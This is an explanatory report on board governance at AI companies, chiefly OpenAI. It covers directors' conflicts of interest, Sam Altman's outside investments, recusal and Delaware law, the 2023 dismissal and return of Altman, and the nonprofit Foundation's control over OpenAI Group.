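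The objection also doesn't fit the two recent cases well. Simo had run consumer apps and a delivery company, and Powell McCormick came from banking and government. Neither is an AI researcher, and OpenAI and Meta could have found other experienced people in those fields. The objection is stronger for safety researchers, who are scarce. A company could give them a shorter wait if its independent directors approved it and published their reasons.

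Disclosure would be less of a burden than a waiting period. A director could be required to tell the other independent directors as soon as talks about a job begin, and the company could publish that date when it announces the appointment. Publishing it earlier would often be unfair, since many directors have another job to protect. Simo was running a listed company in the spring of 2025, and news of the talks would have unsettled its investors and staff.

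But it is hard to say when talks begin. A chief executive who remarks over dinner that a director would make a wonderful president has not offered the job, but the director may well remember the remark at the next vote.

Disclosure also does little if the director keeps voting as before. At a minimum, the director should stay out of decisions about the chief executive's pay and performance. But at an AI company, the chief executive may care far more about a model launch or a change to the safety rules than about pay. A director who withdrew from all such matters would have little left to do, so leaving the board once serious talks start is the cleaner solution. The remaining independent directors could then decide on the appointment without the candidate present. If the talks failed, they could decide whether to invite the candidate back.

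## What conflicts arise when directors have business with the company they oversee?

Directors may want something from an AI company other than a job, such as cheap access to its models or a contract for a firm they own. Six of the nine voting directors of OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, have a business or investment that could gain or lose from its decisions. Chief executive Sam Altman is one of the six. No public evidence shows that any of them voted for private gain, but their ties give them reasons to go easy on management or to want particular products and deals. Recusal, the usual remedy, works much better for some of these ties than for others.

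### Directors who run customers

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that David Vélez's Nubank and Robin Vince's BNY both buy OpenAI's products, and that OpenAI profiles the two banks on its website. The campaign doesn't say how much the banks pay. Both men would probably pass the stock exchanges' payment tests.

Customers want lower prices than the company's stockholders do, but this conflict is fairly mild because boards seldom discuss what one customer pays. Access to new models is a more serious source of conflict. If OpenAI holds back a model that would make fraud checks much cheaper, a bank that has planned around it loses money, and the bank's chief executive may grow impatient with the safety tests causing the delay. But banks are also among the first victims when criminals use AI to break into computer systems, so Vélez and Vince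 may have more reason than most directors to want a dangerous model held back.

### Customers that could become rivals

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, a startup that builds customer service chatbots using OpenAI's models. OpenAI sells businesses tools for building AI agents, so the two companies could easily compete for the same clients. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a service that offers chatbots from several developers in one place. Not For Private Gain calls Poe a major OpenAI customer. Poe already let people build and share their own chatbots when OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT in November 2023.

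Directors in this position learn things that are useful to their own companies. If OpenAI's board hears in January that a customer service product will launch in June, Taylor could change Sierra's plans even if he doesn't vote on the product. OpenAI could withhold the relevant board papers from him, but this is awkward because he chairs the meetings.

Sierra and Poe also depend on OpenAI's managers for good prices and early access to models. Both could survive bad treatment from OpenAI because they can use other developers' models. But a boardroom dispute with Altman could hurt Taylor's or D'Angelo's business, a risk that a retired general like Paul Nakasone doesn't face.

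### Suppliers and investors

Adebayo Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock, the asset manager. His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers, according to Not For Private Gain. The fund benefits when AI companies need more computing capacity, even if it has no contract with OpenAI. Ogunlesi could therefore have an interest in OpenAI growing fast that would not be apparent from any single vote.

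Anthropic director Yasmin Razavi works for Spark Capital, which invested in the company. This arrangement is common at startups, and everyone involved knows which investor she represents. Anthropic has limited the influence of companies that both invest in it and do business with it. Its registration statement describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held primarily by "strategic business partners," so a large supplier that owns those shares can't use them to choose a director.

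### Directors who left

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts with the AI startups that he and his venture capital firm, Greylock, were backing. He had also co-founded Inflection, which was building a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

In messages reproduced in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Altman listed the pros and cons of a director who had co-founded Inflection. He didn't name the director in that passage, but the description fits Hoffman. Altman called him "generally a good board member" who had supported OpenAI when no one else would and had been instrumental in its first deal with Microsoft. Altman thought he cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection, but had been careless because he liked to call himself a co-founder.

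Hoffman had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, which put him on both sides of that first deal but also made him useful. In the messages, Altman also suggested asking new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, which would prevent some conflicts before they reached the board.

Shivon Zilis left the OpenAI board in the same month. She was an executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, and had children with Musk. He incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, that March. Her ties to Musk created a serious conflict whether or not she owned or ran xAI, because any director in that position would find it hard to keep the two companies' secrets separate.

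OpenAI had not filled either seat when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. A resignation removes the conflict but also shrinks the board, so each remaining director's vote counts for more.

Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, announcing it on LinkedIn. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) presumes that he had a conflict of interest but offers no evidence. IBM, which sells its own AI products, had bought Kreps's company, Confluent, in March. Nothing public connects the purchase with his resignation, and his reason remains unclear.

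Kreps's departure left Anthropic with four outside directors. When Vas Narasimhan was appointed, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust now held a majority of the board. Without Kreps, they held three of the six filled seats. loops reported that the seat was still vacant on October 7 and that Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict. A director's resignation can therefore give a chief executive more power if the company leaves such a seat empty.

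AI executives also leave other companies' boards. In April 2026, Mike Krieger, a senior executive at Anthropic, resigned from the board of Figma, which makes design software, as Anthropic moved into design tools. In its filing, Figma ruled out a disagreement as the cause (Anochie, 2026, *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas*). Because AI companies keep entering new markets, a director's outside job can become a conflict within a year, even if the director has done nothing new.

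### Altman's investments

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI but has invested widely elsewhere. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and in which Altman had held stakes. His stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The table shows four of the companies and Reddit, whose shares he had sold by then.

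| Company | Altman's stake at end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | $1.7 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future power |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Handles payments for ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Research with OpenAI's models |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
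| Reddit (social media) | None; over $600 million in March 2024 | $200 million data deal in May 2024 |

A deal's size is a poor guide to how serious the conflict is. The Cerebras contract is enormous, but even if it doubled the value of Altman's shares, he would gain only $3.2 million, which is trivial relative to his fortune.

Helion is a much harder case. Altman owns about a third of the company, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. He put $375 million into its $500 million funding round in 2021 and chaired its board for years. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has shown that fusion can produce power commercially, so its value depends on what investors expect. A contract with a famous customer can raise those expectations before Helion delivers any electricity. If news of an agreement with OpenAI raised Helion's value by a fifth, Altman's stake would gain about $330 million.

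Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes his conflict of interest worse. A founder who owned a third of both companies would have little reason to move money from one to the other. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $300 million, Altman could gain around $100 million on paper and lose nothing directly, though he would risk his reputation and his position at OpenAI.

Altman testified, according to Reuters, that he brought the idea of a Helion partnership to OpenAI's directors in late 2022 and vouched for it. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the two companies made their agreement in 2024 and did not sign it. In practice, he said, the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." He knew of the second agreement, in March 2026, but not its details. He left Helion's board that month, which the company said would allow it to explore future partnerships with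 OpenAI.

OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and Altman described the 2024 agreement as a way to have the option of buying it later, so OpenAI has probably not lost much so far. But the directors first heard about Helion from Altman, who was both its largest backer and their chief executive. They could have refused the agreement, but that would have meant telling Altman that they did not trust his judgment on a company he had supported since 2015.

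Altman took a more active part in the Reddit deal. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

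That uses the word too loosely, because someone who negotiates a deal and leaves others to approve it hasn't withdrawn from the discussion. The terms may still have been fair, but a negotiator can concede a lot before the directors see the draft. A 10% rise in Reddit's share price would have added about $60 million, nearly a third of the contract's value, to a holding the size of his in March 2024.

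OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft responded to Musk's broader case by arguing that he had supported OpenAI's change into a for-profit business and wanted to control it himself. Altman rejected the claims of self-dealing. A U.S. House committee had already asked him for documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the matter before OpenAI goes public. These requests show that officials are concerned, but they aren't findings of wrongdoing by Altman.

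### How boards handle a conflict

A director or executive must first disclose the interest, which many companies ask about in a yearly questionnaire. The other directors, usually with a lawyer's advice, decide whether it matters. If it does, the person leaves the room during the discussion and does not vote. A careful company also withholds the related papers from that person and records the absence in the minutes.

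gizmode's *OpenAIs Sam Altman returns to board after investigation* reports that OpenAI's board issued a new policy on conflicts of interest when Altman rejoined in March 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI had still not disclosed the policy's details, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders can't tell whether it would allow a conflicted executive to propose or negotiate a deal.

Delaware lets a company do business with its own directors and executives. Section 144 of its corporation law, which SB 21 rewrote in 2025, protects such a deal from legal challenge if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith, without gross negligence, and with knowledge of the important facts. Those facts include any part the interested person played in starting or negotiating the deal. If most of the directors have an interest in the deal, the board must use a committee of at least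 two who do not. An informed vote of the disinterested stockholders or proof that the deal was fair to the company can also protect it.

For a deal like Helion's, the directors would need to know that the idea came from Altman, not just that he owned shares. Approval works best when they can also compare the deal with something else. A board could ask another power company for an offer, or hire an adviser whom the chief executive did not choose. Comparison is difficult for fusion because no plant sells fusion power yet, so directors can't look up a market price.

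Under a separate rule, directors and officers may not take for themselves a business opportunity that properly belongs to the company. The classic Delaware case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, president of the candy company Loft, acquired control of Pepsi-Cola for himself while using Loft's money and staff to build the business, and the court made him hand over the Pepsi shares. Courts ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it fits the company's line of business, and whether taking it would conflict with the person's duties.

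OpenAI would have had a weak claim to Altman's early investments in fusion. The rule matters more as AI companies expand into chips, energy and space. GeekWire, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centers in orbit. Altman's family office had invested in Stoke. If Stoke offered him more shares because of those talks, he would be wise to take the offer to OpenAI's board first.

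Delaware law also lets a company give up its claim to certain kinds of business opportunity in advance. Companies with venture capitalists on their boards often do this, because those directors would struggle to do their jobs if one company had a claim to every promising startup they found.

### The ban on sharing directors with competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans a person from serving two competing corporations at once. It goes further than disclosure or recusal because it applies even if the person never passes on a secret. The ban applies only if both companies have more than roughly $50 million in capital and surplus. If the companies start competing after the person took the posts, the law allows a year to resolve the conflict.

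It also has exceptions for small overlaps, including one that applies if either company earns less than 2% of its revenue from products that compete with the other's. A large AI company with annual revenue of $40 billion could therefore sell almost $800 million of customer service agents a year and still share a director with a startup that sells nothing else. The exception would apply even if the startup regarded the AI company as its most dangerous rival, because it depends on the percentage of revenue, not on how much harm the competition does.

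The ban does not stop a director from investing in a competitor or advising its founder. It also does not mention board observers, who attend meetings without a vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the role while antitrust regulators were examining the companies' relationship.

Competition can make recusal impractical even before a court gets involved, as happened at Apple. Eric Schmidt joined Apple's board in 2006, when he was running Google and the two companies were mostly partners. Google then developed the Android phone system and announced an operating system for computers. Schmidt left the board in August 2009, while regulators were looking into the companies' shared directors. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said Schmidt would have had to sit out larger and larger parts of the meetings.

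### Where recusal fails

Recusal works well for a single decision, such as whether to sign a contract, but badly when the conflict concerns the company's whole strategy. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing resources for OpenAI, and he was doing this while he also chaired Helion's board. He can recuse himself from a vote on Helion, but not from deciding how much electricity OpenAI will need in 2032. A plan to build twice as many data centers helps every company that hopes to sell them power, even companies not named in the plan.

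Recusal can also leave too few directors to decide. Not For Private Gain identified six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six vote on the operating company's board. The next table shows which of them might have to step aside from three broad decisions if OpenAI treated every such tie as disqualifying, which is stricter than the law requires.

| Decision | Directors with a relevant tie | Voting directors left |
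|---|---|---|
| Prices and early access for business customers | Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince | 5 |
| Data center and energy plans | Altman, Ogunlesi | 7 |
| A growth plan that covers both | All six | 3 |

The three who remain in the last row are Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. They are enough to form a committee under Delaware law, but three people with other commitments can't run a company's strategy for long. All three joined while Altman was chief executive, which makes them co-opted directors in Coles and colleagues' sense. D'Angelo is the only outside director who joined the board before Altman took that job in 2019, and he is one of the six with a conflict.

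In practice, boards avoid this problem by treating a director's business tie as relevant only if a decision affects the director's company differently from other companies. If OpenAI cuts prices for all businesses, Vélez can vote. This approach is sensible for prices but works less well for safety decisions, because a director whose company relies on new models has a reason to dislike delay even when every other customer waits too. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security, but it is hard to check whether directors have also ignored their own.

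### Would a board without conflicts know enough?

If AI companies kept everyone with a stake in the business off their boards, they would lose most people who understand it. Nearly every large company now buys AI, so a ban on customers would rule out most sitting chief executives. A ban on people with AI investments would rule out most technology investors and many founders. Even safety researchers have commercial ties. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan AI, a startup that tests AI models for security weaknesses.

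Customers also notice things that managers leave out of board papers. Vince's staff would know if an OpenAI agent had made an expensive mistake at BNY, and he could ask whether other customers had reported the same thing. A director with no connection to the industry would have to wait for management to mention it.

This is a good defense of having some directors with ties, but not a majority. It is also stronger for Vince, whose bank would survive without OpenAI, than for Taylor, whose startup builds its products on models like OpenAI's and may have to compete with OpenAI. Companies can also find capable people who are no longer running anything, such as Reed Hastings at Anthropic and Desmond-Hellmann and Nakasone at OpenAI.

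The mix of directors' business ties matters as well as the number. Four customers on a board will tend to have a conflict over the same decision, while a customer, an investor and a supplier will more often have to recuse themselves from different ones. OpenAI already had two directors whose companies used its models when it added Vélez and Vince in July 2026. Two retired bankers would have brought much of the same financial experience and left two more directors able to vote on decisions about its customers.

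## Why was Sam Altman's removal by OpenAI's board reversed in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their own seats. No investor or employee had the legal power to overrule the directors, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors had told them very little about why they had dismissed Altman.

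### Six directors, four votes

Altman and two other co-founders who worked at OpenAI held half of the board's seats. Greg Brockman was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research center on technology and security policy.

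OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, and investors had no seats, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Removing Altman from the six-member board therefore took four votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to join the three outside directors, so Sutskever's vote decided the matter.

Three directors had left the board earlier that year, and OpenAI had not replaced them. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left because of their ties to competing AI companies. The third was Will Hurd, a former congressman.

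| | Directors | Insiders | Outsiders | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Vote on Altman | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After Altman and Brockman's removal | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Interim board | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The nine-member board looked more independent because its outside directors could have dismissed Altman without any insider's vote, but Sutskever did not believe they would. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So the board became more able to act against its chief executive as it lost outside directors, which is hard to explain by their number alone.

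McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and D'Angelo was also a director before Altman became chief executive in 2019. Toner was therefore the only one of the three outside directors who was co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office. The work of Coles and colleagues suggests that such a board would be more willing than most to dismiss Altman, though one case proves little.

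The four votes to remove Altman were also less secure than they look. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. If she had left and a friend of Altman had taken her seat, the other three directors who voted against Altman would not have had a majority.

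### What the directors said Altman kept from them

Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, but the documents need to be read more carefully because Musk's side selected many of them to support his claims, as GeekWire noted of one large batch.

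Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from social media. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Altman called ChatGPT a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. But he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. The main dispute is therefore whether this mattered. A board wouldn't normally vote on a preview of technology it already knew about, though most directors would expect to hear about the release before the public did.

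A more serious allegation concerns a safety review. In a 52-page memo for the outside directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Altman had allegedly misrepresented what Jason Kwon, another senior executive, said about sending GPT-4 Turbo to an internal safety board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He also didn't know whether the model had been reviewed. The allegation remains disputed.

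Other complaints were about how Altman managed people. The memo accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) also mentions an allegation that Altman was not open about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

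These accounts are not fully independent. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's concerns. But at least the complaint about ChatGPT rested on what Toner and McCauley had experienced themselves. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and directors can't do much oversight when they don't believe the person who informs them.

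Sutskever's evidence deserves some extra weight because it went against his own interests. He held an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. However, he now runs a rival AI company.

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Taylor was not on the board in 2022 or for most of 2023, so he could not say from experience how Altman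 had treated the earlier directors.

### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board's public statement had been accurate and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But it also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

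The last finding does not settle whether the removal was justified, because boards may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not force them to. The finding on safety is also narrow, because directors who doubt what they hear about safety reviews have a safety problem even if they can't name an unsafe product. McCauley testified that the board had growing doubts about its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

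Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, served on the special committee. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But Altman had proposed them both, and they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. If they had found that he should have stayed dismissed, they would have restarted the crisis they had joined the board to end.

The trial didn't settle the matter either. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk vowed to appeal. His suit was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit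 business, so even a verdict on the merits would not have decided whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. She called Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news at noon on Friday. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples.

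The directors had removed Brockman from the board but not from his job. He quit within hours, and so did the head of research. McCauley testified under oath that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her account of the calls is secondhand.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team, ready to file on Monday morning. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost roughly $25 billion, or an average of around $32 million for each of the approximately 770 employees. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

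Microsoft's offer made it much cheaper for employees to quit. Many of them owned OpenAI equity, and The Information reported that the dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who stayed without Altman might have seen their equity lose much of its value, and anyone who resigned alone would have given up the unvested part. Microsoft was willing to replace that equity if they all left together. Loyalty to Altman and financial interest favored the same choice, so it is impossible to say how much each mattered.

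Microsoft could also apply pressure through its data centers, which OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on to train and run models, according to Fortune (2023). Other investors also wanted Altman back, including Thrive Capital, which was leading the share sale. Nadella publicly called for changes in how OpenAI was governed, saying that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

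The directors meanwhile looked for alternatives. Over the weekend they talked with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that he didn't know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

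On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. The board said in another statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no details.

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He had worked with the employees for years, but admitted in his deposition that he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way".

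With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, still had a majority without Sutskever. They could have refused to resign. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

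If the board had held out, OpenAI's employees would have carried on with much the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors would have had no say over it. The directors could have been left in charge of a nearly empty company, with less influence over AI than before. This weakened the case for holding out, even though a charity that exists to benefit humanity might do better to close than to build something dangerous.

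By Tuesday the argument was mostly about who would join the new board. Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes a trial exhibit in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, firmly rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged objecting to her and to William Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's executives discussed 14 people in all, according to WIRED.

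Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why nobody Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem.

Although Altman had been dismissed, he had the bargaining power that Hermalin and Weisbach describe, because hundreds of employees had just declared in writing that they would not work for anyone else at OpenAI. He proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He compromised by including D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, giving up his own seat for the time being, and accepting an investigation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too unpredictable and warned Altman that "Your future would be decided by Larry", but Altman accepted Summers.

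### Why the directors lost

Nadella blamed inexperience, telling the jury that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also said the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he added at the trial that it had accepted poor legal advice. Directors who had replaced a chief executive before would probably have found a committed successor and warned their largest investor first.

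But the board had some business experience. D'Angelo had run Quora for years, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for the memo. Hoffman, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, had far more experience than Toner or McCauley, but Sutskever had not thought it feasible to remove Altman while Hoffman and the other departed directors were on the board. With more directors like Hoffman, the board might have avoided a botched dismissal only because it would not have dismissed Altman at all.

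Another explanation is that the board was only formally independent. The directors answered to no investor, but OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's computers or its own staff, whose wealth was tied to the company's share price. This explains well why three directors gave in while they still had a legal majority. It doesn't explain why the staff sided with Altman. Many companies that depend on their employees and investors replace a chief executive without a revolt, and shareholders may well welcome a new one if they think the old one was misleading the board.

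The directors never told OpenAI's employees what Altman had done, so the employees had little reason to think his removal was justified. Nadella said he had no specific explanation either. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati could have helped the board do that by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati didn't realize how much she could influence the outcome.

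The directors could also have gathered better evidence. In his memo, Sutskever suggested several colleagues they might interview, but he recalled no discussion of interviewing them. Even two weeks of interviews by an outside law firm might have produced firsthand accounts that employees and Microsoft would have taken seriously.

Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". A board's chair would normally help organize an inquiry into a chief executive, but OpenAI's chair was Brockman, who reported to Altman as president and was the subject of a second critical memo. If the board had had an independent chair and held regular meetings without its executives, the outside directors could have investigated in secret for longer.

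Altman's supporters have a simpler explanation, that he should never have lost his job. They can point to OpenAI's growth, since investors valued it at $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times the figure in the share sale planned for 2023. But the valuation doesn't show whether he was honest with his directors, who were supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission rather than the share price.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as Musk's expert on nonprofits. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the disputed allegations were true.

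If the accusations are broadly accurate, the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman. If some were misunderstandings, talking to him and Kwon might have cleared them up. The directors gave Altman no chance to answer, so they took a large risk partly on secondhand evidence. They may still have been right about him, and their failure to hear him out wasn't the main reason he came back. Most employees couldn't have known whether the accusations were true, but they liked Altman, the board's announcement was vague, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

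### The board that followed

The interim board consisted of Taylor as chair, Summers, and D'Angelo, who was the only member of the old board to stay, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Altman regained his board seat on March 8, 2024, when OpenAI released WilmerHale's findings, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined with him. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann during the November talks.

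Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. Nadella had wanted directors with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

In some ways this board was better able to dismiss a chief executive than the board that had tried to remove Altman. Six of its seven members were outside directors, so they could act without an insider's vote, and its chair, unlike the previous one, did not work for Altman. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees to report concerns. But every outside director except D'Angelo had joined as part of the deal for Altman's return or after it, and one of them, Simo, agreed to work for Altman 14 months after this board was formed.

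## Can OpenAI's nonprofit oversee a company with nearly the same directors?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the job of overseeing OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has strong legal powers over the company, but most of the directors who would use them would be judging their own decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a better check, because its chair doesn't sit on the company's board and the committee has twice formally asked for model delays. But it depends on the company for most of what it knows.

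### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and the new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a Delaware statement of no objection, summarized in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

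The Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

This control lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. The Foundation's board may give them up, and company directors hold nine of its eleven votes. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, so the state would have some time to respond.

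Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, are the only directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If both boards decide by simple majority, directors who wanted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, would need five of the nine votes on the company's board. Alternatively, six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board would be enough to replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. If Kolter and Christiano were in favor, they would need only four of the nine shared directors, a minority of the company's board.

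Parent companies often put the same people on a subsidiary's board. This causes little trouble when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, because the two have the same financial interests. But the Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group, and the other stockholders have no duty to put its charitable mission ahead of their returns.

The Foundation has its own financial reasons to want the company to grow. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Even if none of the Foundation's directors sat on the company's board, they would have some reason to dislike a costly delay.

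### What OpenAI promised the two states

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in early September 2026. The table draws mainly on that review's findings and also includes Christiano's appointment a few days later.

| Promise | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | In place |
| The SSC belongs to the Foundation and can stop releases | In place |
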